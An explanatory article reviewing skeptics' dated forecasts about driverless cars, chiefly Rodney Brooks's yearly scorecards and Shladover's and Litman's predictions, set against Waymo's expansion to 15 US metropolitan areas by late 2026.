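# Skeptics' dated predictions about driverless cars and how they fared

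## What was being forecast, and what has happened on the roads

A driverless car is driven by software that uses cameras, radar and, in most designs, laser range-finders, with no person responsible for steering or braking. Google's project to build one started in 2009 and later became the company Waymo. From about 2013, carmakers and technology firms told the public to expect such cars within a few years. Some roboticists, transportation researchers and critics of artificial intelligence thought the promised dates much too early and published later ones. These skeptics did not necessarily think driverless cars were impossible.

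Many skeptics of driverless cars made dated forecasts, which name an event and a year and can therefore be checked. An invented example is "Before 2025 no company will sell driverless rides in ten US cities", which could be judged on 1 January 2025 and was right. Much skepticism about technology has no date attached and is harder to test. If someone writes only that driverless cars are harder to build than engineers suppose, every delay supports the claim and any success can be described as late.

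The year in a dated prediction is easier to interpret than the event. Whether the once common promise of "self-driving cars by 2020" came true depends on what counts as a self-driving car. A car buyer would have taken it to mean a private car that goes anywhere by itself, which nobody sold in 2020 and nobody sells now. An investor might have had in mind a taxi without a driver in one district, and that arrived in the suburbs of Phoenix less than three months before the end of 2020. If a test car with an employee in the front seat was enough, the promise had already been met when people made it, since Google's engineers had been riding around California in such cars by 2010.

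### Levels and other vocabulary

Engineers sort these cases with a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and a person must take over when the system signals them to.

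A Level 4 car needs no human driver within stated limits of place, weather or road type. If something fails or the car reaches those limits, it has to come to a safe stop without a person's help. Waymo's taxis in Houston, for example, carry passengers with the driver's seat empty, but only within a mapped zone of about 50 square miles.

A Level 5 car needs no human driver anywhere a person could drive. No such car exists, but one could take a family from Houston to a cabin at the end of a dirt track in Colorado while they all slept. It wouldn't have to handle conditions in which a competent person would refuse to drive, such as a flooded road. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving and under what conditions, not how well the car drives, so a Level 4 taxi could well have fewer crashes per mile than the first Level 5 car.

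Most disputes about the forecasts concern Level 4 taxis, usually called robotaxis, which are hired cars that carry passengers with no driver on board.

A robotaxi's service area is the mapped zone where it will carry passengers. The zone's boundaries depend on permission as well as engineering. In early November 2026, Waymo added three neighborhoods to a Los Angeles service area of 210 square miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*. Riders still could not take a Waymo to or from the city's main airport because the company and the airport's managers were negotiating.

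A safety driver is an employee in the car who can take over the driving. A trip with a safety driver shows little about whether the company trusts the car alone, even if the car does all the driving. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area carry safety drivers, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*, while Waymo's cars on the same streets do not.

Remote assistance is advice or instructions from staff elsewhere. Suppose a delivery truck blocks a lane and the software can't choose a way around it. The car sends a request, and an employee in an office looks through its cameras and suggests a path. The car then follows that path, doing all the steering itself. People disagree about whether a taxi that depends on such help should be called "driverless".

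Waymo starts service in a new city in stages, which it described in July 2026 while preparing Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Its cars first drive with a specialist at the wheel, then either empty or with only Waymo employees as passengers. Waymo then invites members of the public from a waiting list, and some months later it lets in anyone who has the app. Each stage gives a different date for the "arrival" of driverless taxis in that city, and people who argue about a forecast are sometimes just dating the arrival from different stages.

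### From Phoenix to fifteen metropolitan areas

Waymo began selling rides around Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers aboard. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the city's eastern suburbs. This was the first such service in the United States, and October 2020 is the date to use when checking most forecasts about a first driverless taxi.

Waymo opened its San Francisco service in stages between 2022 and 2024, so more than one launch date is defensible. The trade magazine EVMagz dates the launch to 2024, while the Los Angeles Times dates Waymo's driverless rides there to 2022. Waymo started giving rides without a driver to selected members of the public in 2022. California's utilities commission let it charge fares for them at all hours in August 2023, and the company dropped its waiting list in June 2024.

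Waymo had a rival in the city for part of that time. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won the same permission in August 2023. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about them. Within days Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and it never again carried the public without a driver. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. A forecast of how many companies or cities would have robotaxis could therefore score better in September 2023 than in November.

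Los Angeles followed in 2024, then Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June. According to Geo News' *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features*, Waymo served five cities at the turn of the year, two of them through Uber's app. Most of the expansion came in the next nine months. The table includes each metropolitan area from its first public rides without a driver.

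| Date | Areas added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Phoenix | 1 |
| 2022 | San Francisco Bay Area | 2 |
| 2024 | Los Angeles | 3 |
| March 2025 | Austin | 4 |
| June 2025 | Atlanta | 5 |
| January 2026 | Miami | 6 |
| 24 February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 10 |
| 7 April 2026 | Nashville | 11 |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 |
| 14 September 2026 | Las Vegas | 15 |

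Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave the total as 14. Las Vegas, which KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* describes as the company's first move into Nevada, brought it to 15. The total was still 15 in early December, when UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* repeated the figure from the technology site TechCrunch.

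Other people's counts of metropolitan areas can differ by one or two without anyone being mistaken about the cars. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, a blog post that reproduces figures gathered by Bloomberg, Herger (2026) gives 13 metropolitan areas in one sentence and 14 in a table, and says the number is 15 if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. Waymo counts the whole Bay Area as one.

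### When did Waymo reach ten cities?

Several forecasts depend on when driverless cars reached ten cities. By the usual count, that was Tuesday, 24 February 2026. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando that day and put the total at ten "commercial metro areas". WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) and CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas* gave the same number.

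The four new cities were at first open only to people whom Waymo had picked from its waiting list. If the forecast meant a service open to the public, it came true about six months later. Waymo opened to everyone in Miami and Orlando on 15 April, in Dallas on 4 August and in Houston on 20 August. With the five cities from 2025, that makes nine, or ten if Nashville was open to all by then. The next openings, in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, came on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo therefore reached ten cities open to everyone no earlier than 20 August and no later than 14 October.

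In a post of 8 July, Waymo claimed that anyone could download an app and hail a car in "over 10 cities", but its other announcements imply there were at most eight at the time. *Waymo lanza su servicio de robotaxi en Las Vegas*, a report by the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3, mentions that Waymo had launched in San Antonio and then paused, so for part of 2026 its cars were carrying passengers in one fewer city than the official total.

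This could matter for a forecast with a deadline in mid-2026, but not for one with a deadline in 2024 or 2030.

### How much driving the cars do

The most commonly cited figure for Waymo is more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, gave that figure in March 2026, when the company served ten cities. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) still used it in December, when the company served 15, so the present number is presumably higher. Herger guesses at 4 million rides a month, or a little over 900,000 a week, by scaling up the 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area to the size of the whole fleet. This assumes that a taxi in Tampa is as busy as one in San Francisco, which seems doubtful because Tampa had opened only that day. In February, Waymo had told the public to expect a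 million rides a week by the end of the year.

Waymo's fleet passed 4,000 cars in September, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Uber provided about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, according to Liberal.gr, or roughly 260 million a week. That is about 500 times Waymo's weekly rides at the March rate.

Other companies also run robotaxis, including Amazon's Zoox. Of these, Tesla operates in the most cities. According to dpa-AFX, it offers driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Waymo already serves all six, so Tesla does not increase the number of American metropolitan areas with robotaxis. Tesla's zones cover parts of each city and mostly avoid highways, according to UA.News. Its taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, while Waymo reported more than 270 million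 through the end of June.

### What does not exist

No company sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is, despite its name, a driver-assistance product at Level 2 on the SAE scale. A new version reached its first customers in November 2026, and *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), from the motoring site Paul Tan, notes that the driver must still watch the road at all times. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in December 2026 that the product had 1.7 million paying users.

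Tesla's next step would not change the answer. The company now expects the first customers' cars to drive unsupervised around the second quarter of 2027. In April, Musk had said customers would "probably" have the feature by the end of 2026. UA.News reports that the cars would drive unsupervised only within Tesla's taxi network and its taxi zones. That would be Level 4 in a privately owned car, which would be new but still far short of the Colorado cabin example. Musk has conceded that the computers in Tesla's older cars can never run the software without supervision, so their owners will not get even this limited version.

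Most American cities have no driverless service either. The federal government recognizes nearly 400 metropolitan areas, and Waymo serves 15. It does not serve New York, Chicago, Philadelphia, Boston, Seattle or Washington, though it promised in March 2025 to offer service in Washington in 2026.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026), a friendly account of the expansion, grants the critics' point that Waymo's service doesn't cover the whole of any city, let alone its suburbs. In Houston, it covers 50 of the city's more than 600 square miles. In some cities, the cars also stay off the freeways within the service area. In January 2026, Geo News listed freeway routes only in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it had not yet begun testing its cars without a driver on the freeways there.

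## Rodney Brooks's predictions of 2018 and his yearly scorecard

Every January since 2019, Rodney Brooks has publicly scored his own forecasts about driverless cars. Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. He directed its AI Lab from 1997 and then its combined laboratory for computer science and AI until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and the robot companies Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI. The columnist Michael Hiltzik, who admires him, writes that he is no Luddite. In 2017 Brooks sat on the advisory board of Toyota's research institute, so he also had a small stake in the car industry.

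On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a blog post, *My Dated Predictions* (2018), with three tables of forecasts on cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making wild claims about AI and faced no consequences for being wrong. So he dated each of his own predictions, left the post online for anyone to check, and promised to review it every 1 January until 2050, when he would have just turned 95 and, he supposed, would be too tired to keep arguing about who had been right.

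In the same post, he predicted that people would insist that things he had placed in the future had already happened.

### Why he expected a slow arrival

"Having ideas is easy," Brooks wrote. He thought making an idea work was hard and getting it into wide use was harder still. To estimate how hard, he looked at how much of a technology already existed. Electric cars were comparatively easy because manufacturers had been making brakes, seats and windows for a century. The hyperloop, a scheme to send passenger capsules through long tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, was very hard because nobody had built any part of it.

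Brooks's rule of thumb was that if nobody has shown a thing working even in a laboratory, it is a very long way off, and if it exists only as a prototype, it is still a long way off. If it is already in wide use and needs only gradual improvement, the improved version may come fairly soon, provided people want it.

By this rule, driverless cars were still a long way off in January 2018. Prototypes had existed for 30 years. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself 20 kilometers on a public freeway at 90 kilometers an hour, with people inside. Researchers had improved the driving since then, but Brooks thought they had neglected most of what a taxi business needs, such as ways to pick passengers up, drop them off and deal with them during the ride. Waymo had started running cars with nobody in them around Phoenix only weeks before he wrote.

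Brooks used IPv6 as an example of how slowly even finished technology can spread. Engineers defined this new internet addressing system in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. By the end of 2017, IPv6's share of traffic ranged from under 2 percent to just over 20 percent, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks admitted that his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010.

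Brooks therefore said that his milestones were about lasting businesses, not demonstrations, and that the test would be whether the owners of driverless taxis made money. He has applied this test unevenly. He counted companies' losses against them in his early reviews, but did not mention profit when, in 2026, he relaxed the conditions for one of his taxi forecasts.

His other reasons come from two 2017 essays about the streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Brooks described how people there cross the road. They step off the curb, look at the driver, and walk on once the driver has noticed them. A driverless car can't return the look. If it gives way to everyone, it may sit at a busy crossing for hours with angry drivers behind it, and teenagers may pretend to step out just to make it stop. Owners might also misbehave, for example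 by sending an empty car round the block while they shop. He expected the public to tolerate very few deaths, perhaps fewer than ten a year, even though human drivers were killing 35,000 people a year in the United States. In *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, a version of the argument for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that such surprises would delay mass deployment for many years.

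Brooks's argument about pedestrians and other drivers has held up less well than his argument about public tolerance. After a year of driving among Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Brooks (2025) reported that they took their turn at four-way stops "pretty well" and had become more assertive, much like human drivers. But one injured pedestrian, together with Cruise's misleading account of the crash, was enough to take Cruise's cars off the road.

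In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, Brooks listed situations that are individually rare but common taken together. When a stopped vehicle blocks a narrow one-way street, a human driver honks gently at someone texting, honks hard at a plumber's van, waits behind a parcel truck, turns off to escape a garbage truck, and doesn't honk if someone is helping a frail person out of a car. Brooks once reached the end of his own one-way street and found that roadworks had closed the only street he could legally turn into. With no legal way out, he broke the law. An empty self-driving car would have to break the law too, or wait there while other empty cars lined up behind it. He also listed police hand signals, tow trucks and handwritten parking notices, and suspected that cars would need human-level intelligence to get all of this right.

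Brad Templeton, who also writes about driverless cars, objected in the essay's comments. He called it a common mistake to notice a hard case and conclude that it would take decades to solve. Engineers put every odd event that any test car meets into a simulator, generate a thousand variants and test each new version of the software on all of them. The cars can avoid troublesome streets and call a control center for help if they get stuck. Templeton thought cars would reach Brooks's neighborhood much sooner than he had previously expected.

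Brooks replied that he and Templeton agreed on everything except how long it would take, and that in his neighborhood it "may be thirty years away." Nine years later, Waymo handles odd cases much as Templeton described, with simulation and a staffed control center, but it still doesn't serve the Boston area.

In November 2025, Brooks encountered an edge case of the kind he had described in 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, a FedEx truck was unloading a long pallet outside his house on a steep San Francisco street when an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past the overhanging load. Each time, he walked toward the car to force it back. It eventually turned around and left, he infers because a human instructed it to. One incident is not enough to establish how often the cars fail this way.

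### How he marks the forecasts

Brooks dates events in three ways. NET (no earlier than) 2028 means the event will not happen before 2028. BY 2031 seems to mean it will happen by the end of 2031, since in one example he counts a BY 2018 forecast as right if the event happened during 2018. NIML (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050. Some events have both a NET and a BY date, giving a window between the two.

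Each January he looks for dates that he can now judge and colors them. He explains the colors most fully in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*:

- Green means that the forecast was accurate.
- Red means that he was too pessimistic, because the event came before his NET date.
- Dark blue means that he was too optimistic, because a BY date passed and the event had not happened.
- Light blue, which he said he might use, is for a NET forecast that was correct but whose event has still not happened years later.

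A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks dated driverless taxis in 50 big cities NET 2028. If the fiftieth city still doesn't have them on 1 January 2028, he can count the forecast as correct, whether they arrive later that year, in 2045 or never. A forecaster who chose very late dates for every new technology would seldom be wrong, but readers would learn very little. Brooks's dates are more informative because many executives were promising similar things for earlier years.

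The car table has 18 rows, and 12 of them concern driverless cars. Ten of those 12 have only a NET date, and one is NIML. The remaining row, about closing part of a city to human drivers, has both a NET and a BY date, so it is the only one that can turn dark blue. Light blue partly makes up for this, but only where Brooks chooses to apply it.

In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing." He uses it when an event seems to have happened much earlier than he forecast, but the companies rely on human help and so, in his view, haven't delivered what they promised. The obvious case is Waymo's service in San Francisco, which looks a lot like a taxi service he had dated no earlier than (NET) 2032. Only an early arrival can make a NET forecast wrong, so this category takes in forecasts that would otherwise be red. Brooks may be right about the human help, but these rows are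 better counted as disputed than as correct.

Brooks says he has never altered the wording or dates of the original tables, but he seems to have changed one date by mistake. In the 2018 post, and still in January 2021, he predicted the first driverless taxi service in a major city no earlier than 2022. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* and every later table, the date is no earlier than 2021. The change doesn't help his prediction, because Waymo's driverless service around Phoenix, if it counts, opened before either year.

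### The forecasts and what happened

| Forecast | Date given in 2018 | What happened | Brooks's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public freeway lane only for cars driving themselves | NET 2021 | None by 2021, and nobody seemed to be working on one | Accurate; changed in 2022 to too optimistic |
| Such a lane where the cars communicate and drive faster and closer together | NET 2024 | None by 2024, and no plans for one | Called in January 2024 |
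| Driverless package delivery in small parts of a major city | NET 2023 | None by 2023; Amazon had dropped its project | Accurate |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 | None by 2023 | Accurate |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 | Waymo in three areas at the end of 2024 and in ten on 24 February 2026, but not with cars that people also drive | Called in January 2025; he now thinks it unlikely before 2050 |
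| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 | Accurate, called 18 months early |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | No Waymo service in Boston or New York | Open |
| A major city closes a sizable district to parking and human drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No city had done so by July 2026 | NET accurate, called early; BY still open |

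Brooks has not been wrong on any of these rows, but he deserves little credit for several of them. In January 2017 he thought that self-parking garages and truck convoys in special freeway lanes would be easier than taxis in limited areas of big cities and would come first, but only the taxis came.

In his January 2022 review, Brooks put this down to his own hubris. He had assumed that other people would see the sense in these modest projects and work on them. Instead, everyone had pursued the promise of a car that needed no help from the road, and work like that of the 1990s National Automated Highway System Consortium had stopped. He asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that something would not happen soon when nobody was trying to do it. In response, he changed the color for the lanes to light blue. He marked the garages green a year later, although his explanation for both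 was the same.

The ten-city prediction is a better test because a company was trying to make it come true. Brooks had said only that it would not happen before 2025. By the usual count, Waymo reached ten cities almost 14 months after the earliest date he had allowed, so his prediction was correct and fairly close. On a strict reading, the event still hasn't happened, because he had specified cars that people would also drive themselves. Tesla was then promising customers that they could rent out their own cars as driverless taxis, and in January 2025 Brooks wrote that he "got suckered" by the hype.

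The forecast that a city would close a district to human drivers is the only one Brooks could get wrong by being too optimistic. He reasoned that driverless cars would do best with no people driving among them, so some city would clear a district to attract them. By July 2026 he knew of no city that had considered the idea, except possibly Singapore, and he described the later date as "in grave danger."

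### The scorecards from 2019 to 2026

Brooks published the first review of his predictions, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, when every announced taxi service still used safety drivers. By the second, in January 2020, he had begun to worry that he had been too optimistic.

Brooks called his January 2021 review boring. Five forecasts across all three tables were green, the same five as a year earlier. He did not accept the pandemic as an excuse for the optimists' failed forecasts. He argued that forecasts fail because people underestimate how many unexpected things get in the way of a new technology, and that Covid was one more of them. He also gave reporters a list of questions to ask any company that claimed to be testing driverless cars, including whether an employee is in the car, whether another car follows to protect it, and at what hours and on which streets it runs.

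The counts in these reviews need some care, because Brooks copies his explanatory paragraphs from one year to the next. In January 2021 he wrote that no date was red yet, but also that one AI forecast had been too pessimistic, and a year later he wrote that he had colored one date red in 2021. In January 2022 he again gave five greens. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* gives 14, four of them new, so there must have been ten the year before. The 2023 figures of 14 green, one red and the first dark blue look the most reliable. The dark blue forecast was not about driverless cars, since the only BY date among the driverless car forecasts is 2031.

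By then others shared Brooks's doubts. Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo, their joint driverless-car venture, after spending $3.6 billion. Brooks had also taken three driverless trips with Cruise in San Francisco on one evening in May 2022. The car went ten blocks out of its way, apparently to avoid traffic, and made three right turns where a person would have made one left. He reckoned that the service was half as fast as an ordinary ride-hailing car. He congratulated Cruise and called its deployment more impressive than any other company's, but Cruise had only about 32 cars and was losing $5 million a day, and he judged it "decades away from profitability." General Motors stopped funding the service less than two years after that review, so his judgment can't be tested.

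The January 2024 review came out ten weeks after California suspended Cruise. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), a Los Angeles Times column about the review, suggested that robotaxis had at first confounded the skeptics, who then felt vindicated when the authorities ordered the cars off the streets. The order applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept driving in San Francisco and opened to everyone there five months after the review.

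A year later Waymo served three cities, Brooks's case was harder to argue, and he introduced "hemming and hawing." He also argued that the country had been wrong to stop building roads with shared sensors. If governments and companies had continued, he wrote, freeways would now be guiding everyone's cars at a fraction of the cost per vehicle. He offered no estimate to support this.

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that his eight years of forecasts in all three fields had held up "pretty well" overall, though he had been a little too optimistic. For cars, "too optimistic" is a fair description of his forecasts about lanes, garages and closed districts, but an odd one of his taxi forecasts, since the only serious criticism of those is that they were too pessimistic.

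### The house cleaning and the fifty-city forecast

In July 2026 Brooks stopped using the long tables. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) gives two reasons: few dates were left in the near future, and many things had gone in directions that nobody expected in 2018. He first colored seven forecasts ahead of time, which left 19 open across the three fields, five of them NIML. Only four of the 19 concern driverless cars. He will still write a review every January and mention each remaining forecast when its date arrives.

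The boldest of Brooks's seven early calls was on his prediction that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. He marked it as accurate with 18 months to go. He had originally meant taxis with no human help, but for this call he agreed to count services like Waymo's, where remote staff can step in, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. That change makes the forecast easier to prove wrong. He argued that Waymo would double from five cities to ten during 2026 and would then have to quintuple to 50 in 2027. He couldn't see that happening, particularly after Waymo had pulled its cars off freeways in May following safety incidents and contributed to traffic jams in San Francisco on the Fourth of July.

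His figures were already out of date. Waymo had 11 metropolitan areas when he wrote and 15 by mid-September, triple its number at the start of 2026. To reach 50 before 2028, it would have to grow by a factor of 3.3, not 5. Another year of growth at the 2026 rate would take it to 45.

Counting cities instead of metropolitan areas could close some of the remaining gap. Brooks wrote about cities, but Waymo's figure of 15 is for metropolitan areas. It therefore doesn't count San José or the Phoenix suburb of Chandler separately, though both are among the 100 biggest US cities and have Waymo service. Including Tesla and Zoox would not raise the count, since they offer driverless rides only in places where Waymo already does.

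Brooks's prediction still looks safe when the cities are counted one by one. Waymo added ten areas in 2026 and would need about 35 more by the end of 2027, or nearly three a month. It has opened more than three in a month only twice, in February and September 2026. Each new city needs mapping, depots, staff and permits, and tripling from 15 cities means preparing 30 at once, compared with ten when tripling from five. Brooks also noted that Waymo had not said it would try. He will very probably be right, but with less room to spare than he thought in July. Until 1 January 2028, his green mark is still a forecast, made with eight more years of evidence than the original prediction.

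### His prediction of 2025

In March 2025 Brooks posted five new predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036, including one about driverless cars. He wrote that Waymo first, and Amazon's Zoox second, would determine whether such cars succeed or are abandoned in the United States, and that "no one else matters." He said the measure to watch was how often humans have to intervene, because that determines profit.

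Brooks first reviewed this in January 2026. He argued that if Waymo and Zoox both failed, nobody else would be able to raise the money, and the idea would be shelved for many years however well the technology worked. He dismissed Tesla, which then had an employee in the front seat of its taxis in Austin, as "not on a path to becoming a real service." Nine months later Tesla was offering driverless rides in six metropolitan areas. Its cars had driven less than 1 percent as far without supervision as Waymo's, so Brooks may yet be right about which companies matter, but he was too quick to rule Tesla out.

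A robotaxi saves the cost of a driver, but if the cars need help often, the company has to pay enough people to provide it, and the saving shrinks. Brooks's example was a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that this was safe. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo responded by changing the software so that the cars would act more decisively in an outage. Brooks thought the company was removing a safety check that it should have stopped needing before deploying so widely. The change also shows that a company can reduce the rate of intervention through programming, as Waymo would have to do to succeed on Brooks's terms.

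Brooks did not say what rate would be low enough, or exactly what counts as an intervention. In the same review he mentioned gig workers whom Waymo pays around $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. Such visits cost money even if they don't count as interventions. The companies don't publish the rate for remote help. In January 2025 Brooks put it at once every mile or two, citing unnamed reports, and a year later at once every few miles. These estimates are too vague to show whether the rate fell over that year.

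## Transportation researchers: Steven Shladover and Todd Litman

Transportation researchers Steven Shladover and Todd Litman both published late dates for driverless cars before Brooks, a roboticist, did. (Stephen Zoepf, another transportation researcher, made a wager.) Shladover's best-known date is 2075 and Litman's is 2060, but both men gave those years for milestones much harder to reach than a driverless taxi in Phoenix.

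### The car that Shladover dated to 2075

Shladover, an engineer, has worked on transportation technology for more than 50 years. He helped found California PATH, a research program at the University of California, Berkeley, and was still helping to manage it when he wrote *What "Self-Driving" Cars Will Really Look Like* for Scientific American in June 2016. Carlos Ghosn, then head of Nissan, was promising automated cars by 2020. Shladover replied that nobody expected Level 5 cars on the market by then, and that people had misled the public by using the word "self-driving" loosely.

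Shladover predicted that cars able to drive themselves "in every situation" would not arrive until 2075. He added that it could certainly happen sooner, "but not by much." He didn't say how much sooner, so it would be debatable whether a Level 5 car on sale in 2065 proved him wrong, though one on sale in 2045 clearly would.

Shladover used to say that Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, but people began quoting him as saying that it would arrive in 2040. In Brooks's terms, they turned a NET date into a BY date. Shladover gave no calculation for either 2040 or 2075 and did not explain the 35-year change. Since he brought up 2075 right after complaining about the misquotation, he may have wanted a year too distant to be mistaken for a promise.

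### Why he thought it would take so long

Shladover began with how rarely people crash. In the United States in 2011, there was a fatal crash about once in every 3.3 million hours of driving and a crash with injuries about once in every 64,000 hours. Someone driving day and night would average more than seven years between injury crashes and about 377 years between fatal ones. He thought an automated car should be at least as safe as human drivers. He asked readers to consider how often their laptops froze, when in traffic a delay of even a tenth of a second can be dangerous.

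Shladover thought writing software for driverless cars would take basic breakthroughs, and that checking it would be as hard as writing it. Engineers could prove mathematically that a very simple program would never fail in certain ways, but they had no way to do this for a program large enough to drive a car. In aviation, checking the software already accounted for half the cost of a new aircraft. Yet an autopilot seldom has to deal with more than one or two other planes and has tens of seconds to react, while a car has to follow dozens of vehicles and obstacles and decide within a fraction of a second.

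Testing the finished car on the road also seemed impractical to him, because dangerous situations are so rare that a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions, to encounter enough of them.

Waymo has now covered that distance, with more than 270 million driverless miles, though mostly by running a business rather than by testing first. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Shladover's 3.3 million hours come to about 100 million miles. Over Waymo's distance, human drivers at the 2011 rate would have had two or three fatal crashes, too few for a reliable comparison. They would also have had about 140 crashes with injuries, which is enough if the comparison accounts for the kinds of road involved. Shladover was right about how much evidence was needed, but a company could gather it while operating, starting on a few suburban streets.

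Shladover's argument about cost also applies better to cars for sale than to taxis. Aircraft makers get reliability by installing several copies of every important system. He ruled this out for cars because ordinary families have to be able to afford them. A robotaxi earns fares for much of the day, so its owner can spend more on equipment than a family can.

He was doubtful about machine learning too. He pictured each car learning from its own experience, so that two identical cars would behave differently after a year in different traffic, and nobody could vouch for either. A company can avoid this by training the software centrally and installing the same version in every car. Engineers can then test each new version before release, roughly as Templeton described to Brooks.

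Shladover also listed everyday things that were hard for computers: left turns across traffic, changing road surfaces, snow and ice, police officers directing cars, crossing guards, emergency vehicles, and pedestrians who run into the street. Some of these difficulties lasted for years, as Brooks found when his Cruise car avoided a left turn in 2022. But Waymo's taxis now drive among pedestrians in San Francisco, the sort of place where Shladover had joked that people should walk or take the subway. They are still largely untested in snow, because only Denver among Waymo's 15 areas regularly gets a lot of it, and the public has been riding there only since September 2026.

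### The uses he expected by 2026

The 2075 date is only half of the forecast in Shladover's article. He also thought Level 4 cars would probably arrive within ten years, by about June 2026, and called the uses he had in mind "possible—even inevitable—and soon." Level 4 cars arrived in time, with Waymo's Phoenix service in 2020, but he was much less successful at predicting where they would drive.

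Shladover expected private cars on freeways to be the most widespread use. The owner would let the car drive on certain stretches that engineers had mapped in detail, including the signs and lane markings, probably only in fair weather. If something broke, the car would get to a safe place without help. He had some reason to expect this, because most big carmakers were working on such systems and Volvo planned to test 100 prototypes in Gothenburg the following year. Ten years later, no carmaker was selling a Level 4 car to the public. Tesla's plan for 2027 comes closest, but it covers only the company's taxi zones.

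Waymo's taxis started on ordinary streets, still had few freeway routes at the start of 2026, and withdrew from freeways that May. Shladover had thought freeways would be easier because they have no pedestrians or crossing traffic. But mistakes are worse at high speed, as he noted elsewhere in the article. He thought driverless shuttles would work in pedestrian zones because a vehicle that brakes for no reason at low speed merely annoys its passengers.

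He also expected those shuttles in business parks and on university campuses. Waymo has since solved a harder version of the same problem with taxis that drive in mixed traffic and at higher speeds.

Shladover wrote that the ten years would also, "in all probability," bring garages where drivers leave their cars at the entrance and the cars park themselves. Brooks made a similar forecast and found no profitable garage of this kind by 2023. Shladover had not said the garages would be profitable, so even one that lost money would make him right. He also thought that bus-only roads and truck-only lanes would soon allow more automation, because they keep other traffic away. Both he and Brooks, who forecast special freeway lanes, were too optimistic that somebody would build separate places for driverless vehicles.

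Shladover was more pessimistic about Level 3, which relies on a person as the backup. A driver who has been watching the scenery or sleeping is hard to re-engage in an emergency. Some carmakers had told him they would skip Level 3, and he thought it might never happen except in slow traffic jams. According to the University of Michigan (2026), BMW and Mercedes-Benz were the first to offer Level 3 cars. Whether this contradicts his prediction depends on how much those cars can do beyond driving in slow traffic jams.

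### How Litman makes his forecasts

Todd Litman founded and runs the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, an independent research organization. He first published *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* in 2013 and has been revising it since. He writes for planners, who have to decide now on roads, garages and bus routes that will last for decades, and they use his work. The National Academies' *Factors Considered for Estimating ADS Market Penetration*, for example, includes a curve adapted from his 2019 edition.

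Shladover asked how hard the engineering was. Litman mostly asks how quickly people would buy the cars once they existed, and he answers by looking at earlier technologies. In the latest edition, dated 19 April 2026, Litman (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, gives these examples:

| Technology | Time to spread | Usual extra cost | Eventual share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
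| Automatic transmission | 50 years | $1,500 | 90% in the US, 50% worldwide |
| Air bags | 25 years | A few hundred dollars | 100%, because US law required them |
| Navigation systems | More than 30 years | $500 and falling | Uncertain, probably over 80% |
| Hybrid engines | More than 25 years | $5,000 | Uncertain, about 4% so far |

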